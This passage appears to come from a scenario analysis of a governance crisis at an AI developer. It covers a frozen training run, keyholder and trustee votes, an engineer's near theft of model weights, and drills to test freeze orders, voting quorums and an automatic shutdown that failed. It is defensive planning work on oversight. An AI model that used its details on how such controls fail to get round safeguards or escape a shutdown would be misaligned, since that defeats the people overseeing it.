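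On day 5 the dismissed chief executive sues to get the job back. On day 9 an evaluator has checked the safeguards on the paused training run, and three keyholders, one from each group, approve restarting it. The delayed model passes its remaining tests and goes on sale on day 22. By day 30, 110 employees have resigned. The trustees extend the freeze until day 90 but drop the ban on new training runs.

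A judge upholds the dismissal on day 64, and on day 76 the directors appoint a permanent chief executive by five votes to one. The new chief executive's team spends two weeks taking over from the interim managers. On day 90 the freeze ends, the suppliers cancel the keyholders' special rights, and the interim authority publishes its accounts. It has spent $24 million of the $40 million set aside, mostly on bonuses for the 150 essential staff who stayed.

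### Two near failures, and how a drill would find them

The first near failure occurred because the third supplier's contact form was out of date. Only the limit on transfer speed stopped the engineer from taking the weights. At 10 gigabits per second, the transfer would have finished in less than half an hour, more than five hours before the supplier acted. A drill on a quiet Sunday could expose the problem without affecting customers. The company secretary would send every supplier a signed order to freeze an empty test account, then time the replies. The third supplier's refusal would reveal the outdated form.

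The other was the vote at hour 71. One trustee had a conflict of interest, so the remaining four all had to take part, and one of them was on a long flight until hour 70. If each trustee had an 80 per cent chance of being reachable in time, the chance of reaching all four was 41 per cent. If the vote had failed, the freeze would have lapsed an hour later and the interim chief executive could have released the untested model.

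The trustees could test for this weakness by practising a vote on a harmless motion at short notice, with one trustee chosen at random to stand aside. They might then lower the threshold to three votes, which would raise the chance of a valid vote from 41 to 82 per cent. But that would also make it easier for a faction to prolong the freeze, so they might prefer to appoint substitutes.

The drill should also stop and restart a small live training run. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitor worked and the person who answered it did their job, but the automatic shutdown failed, a failure that neither could have shown in advance.
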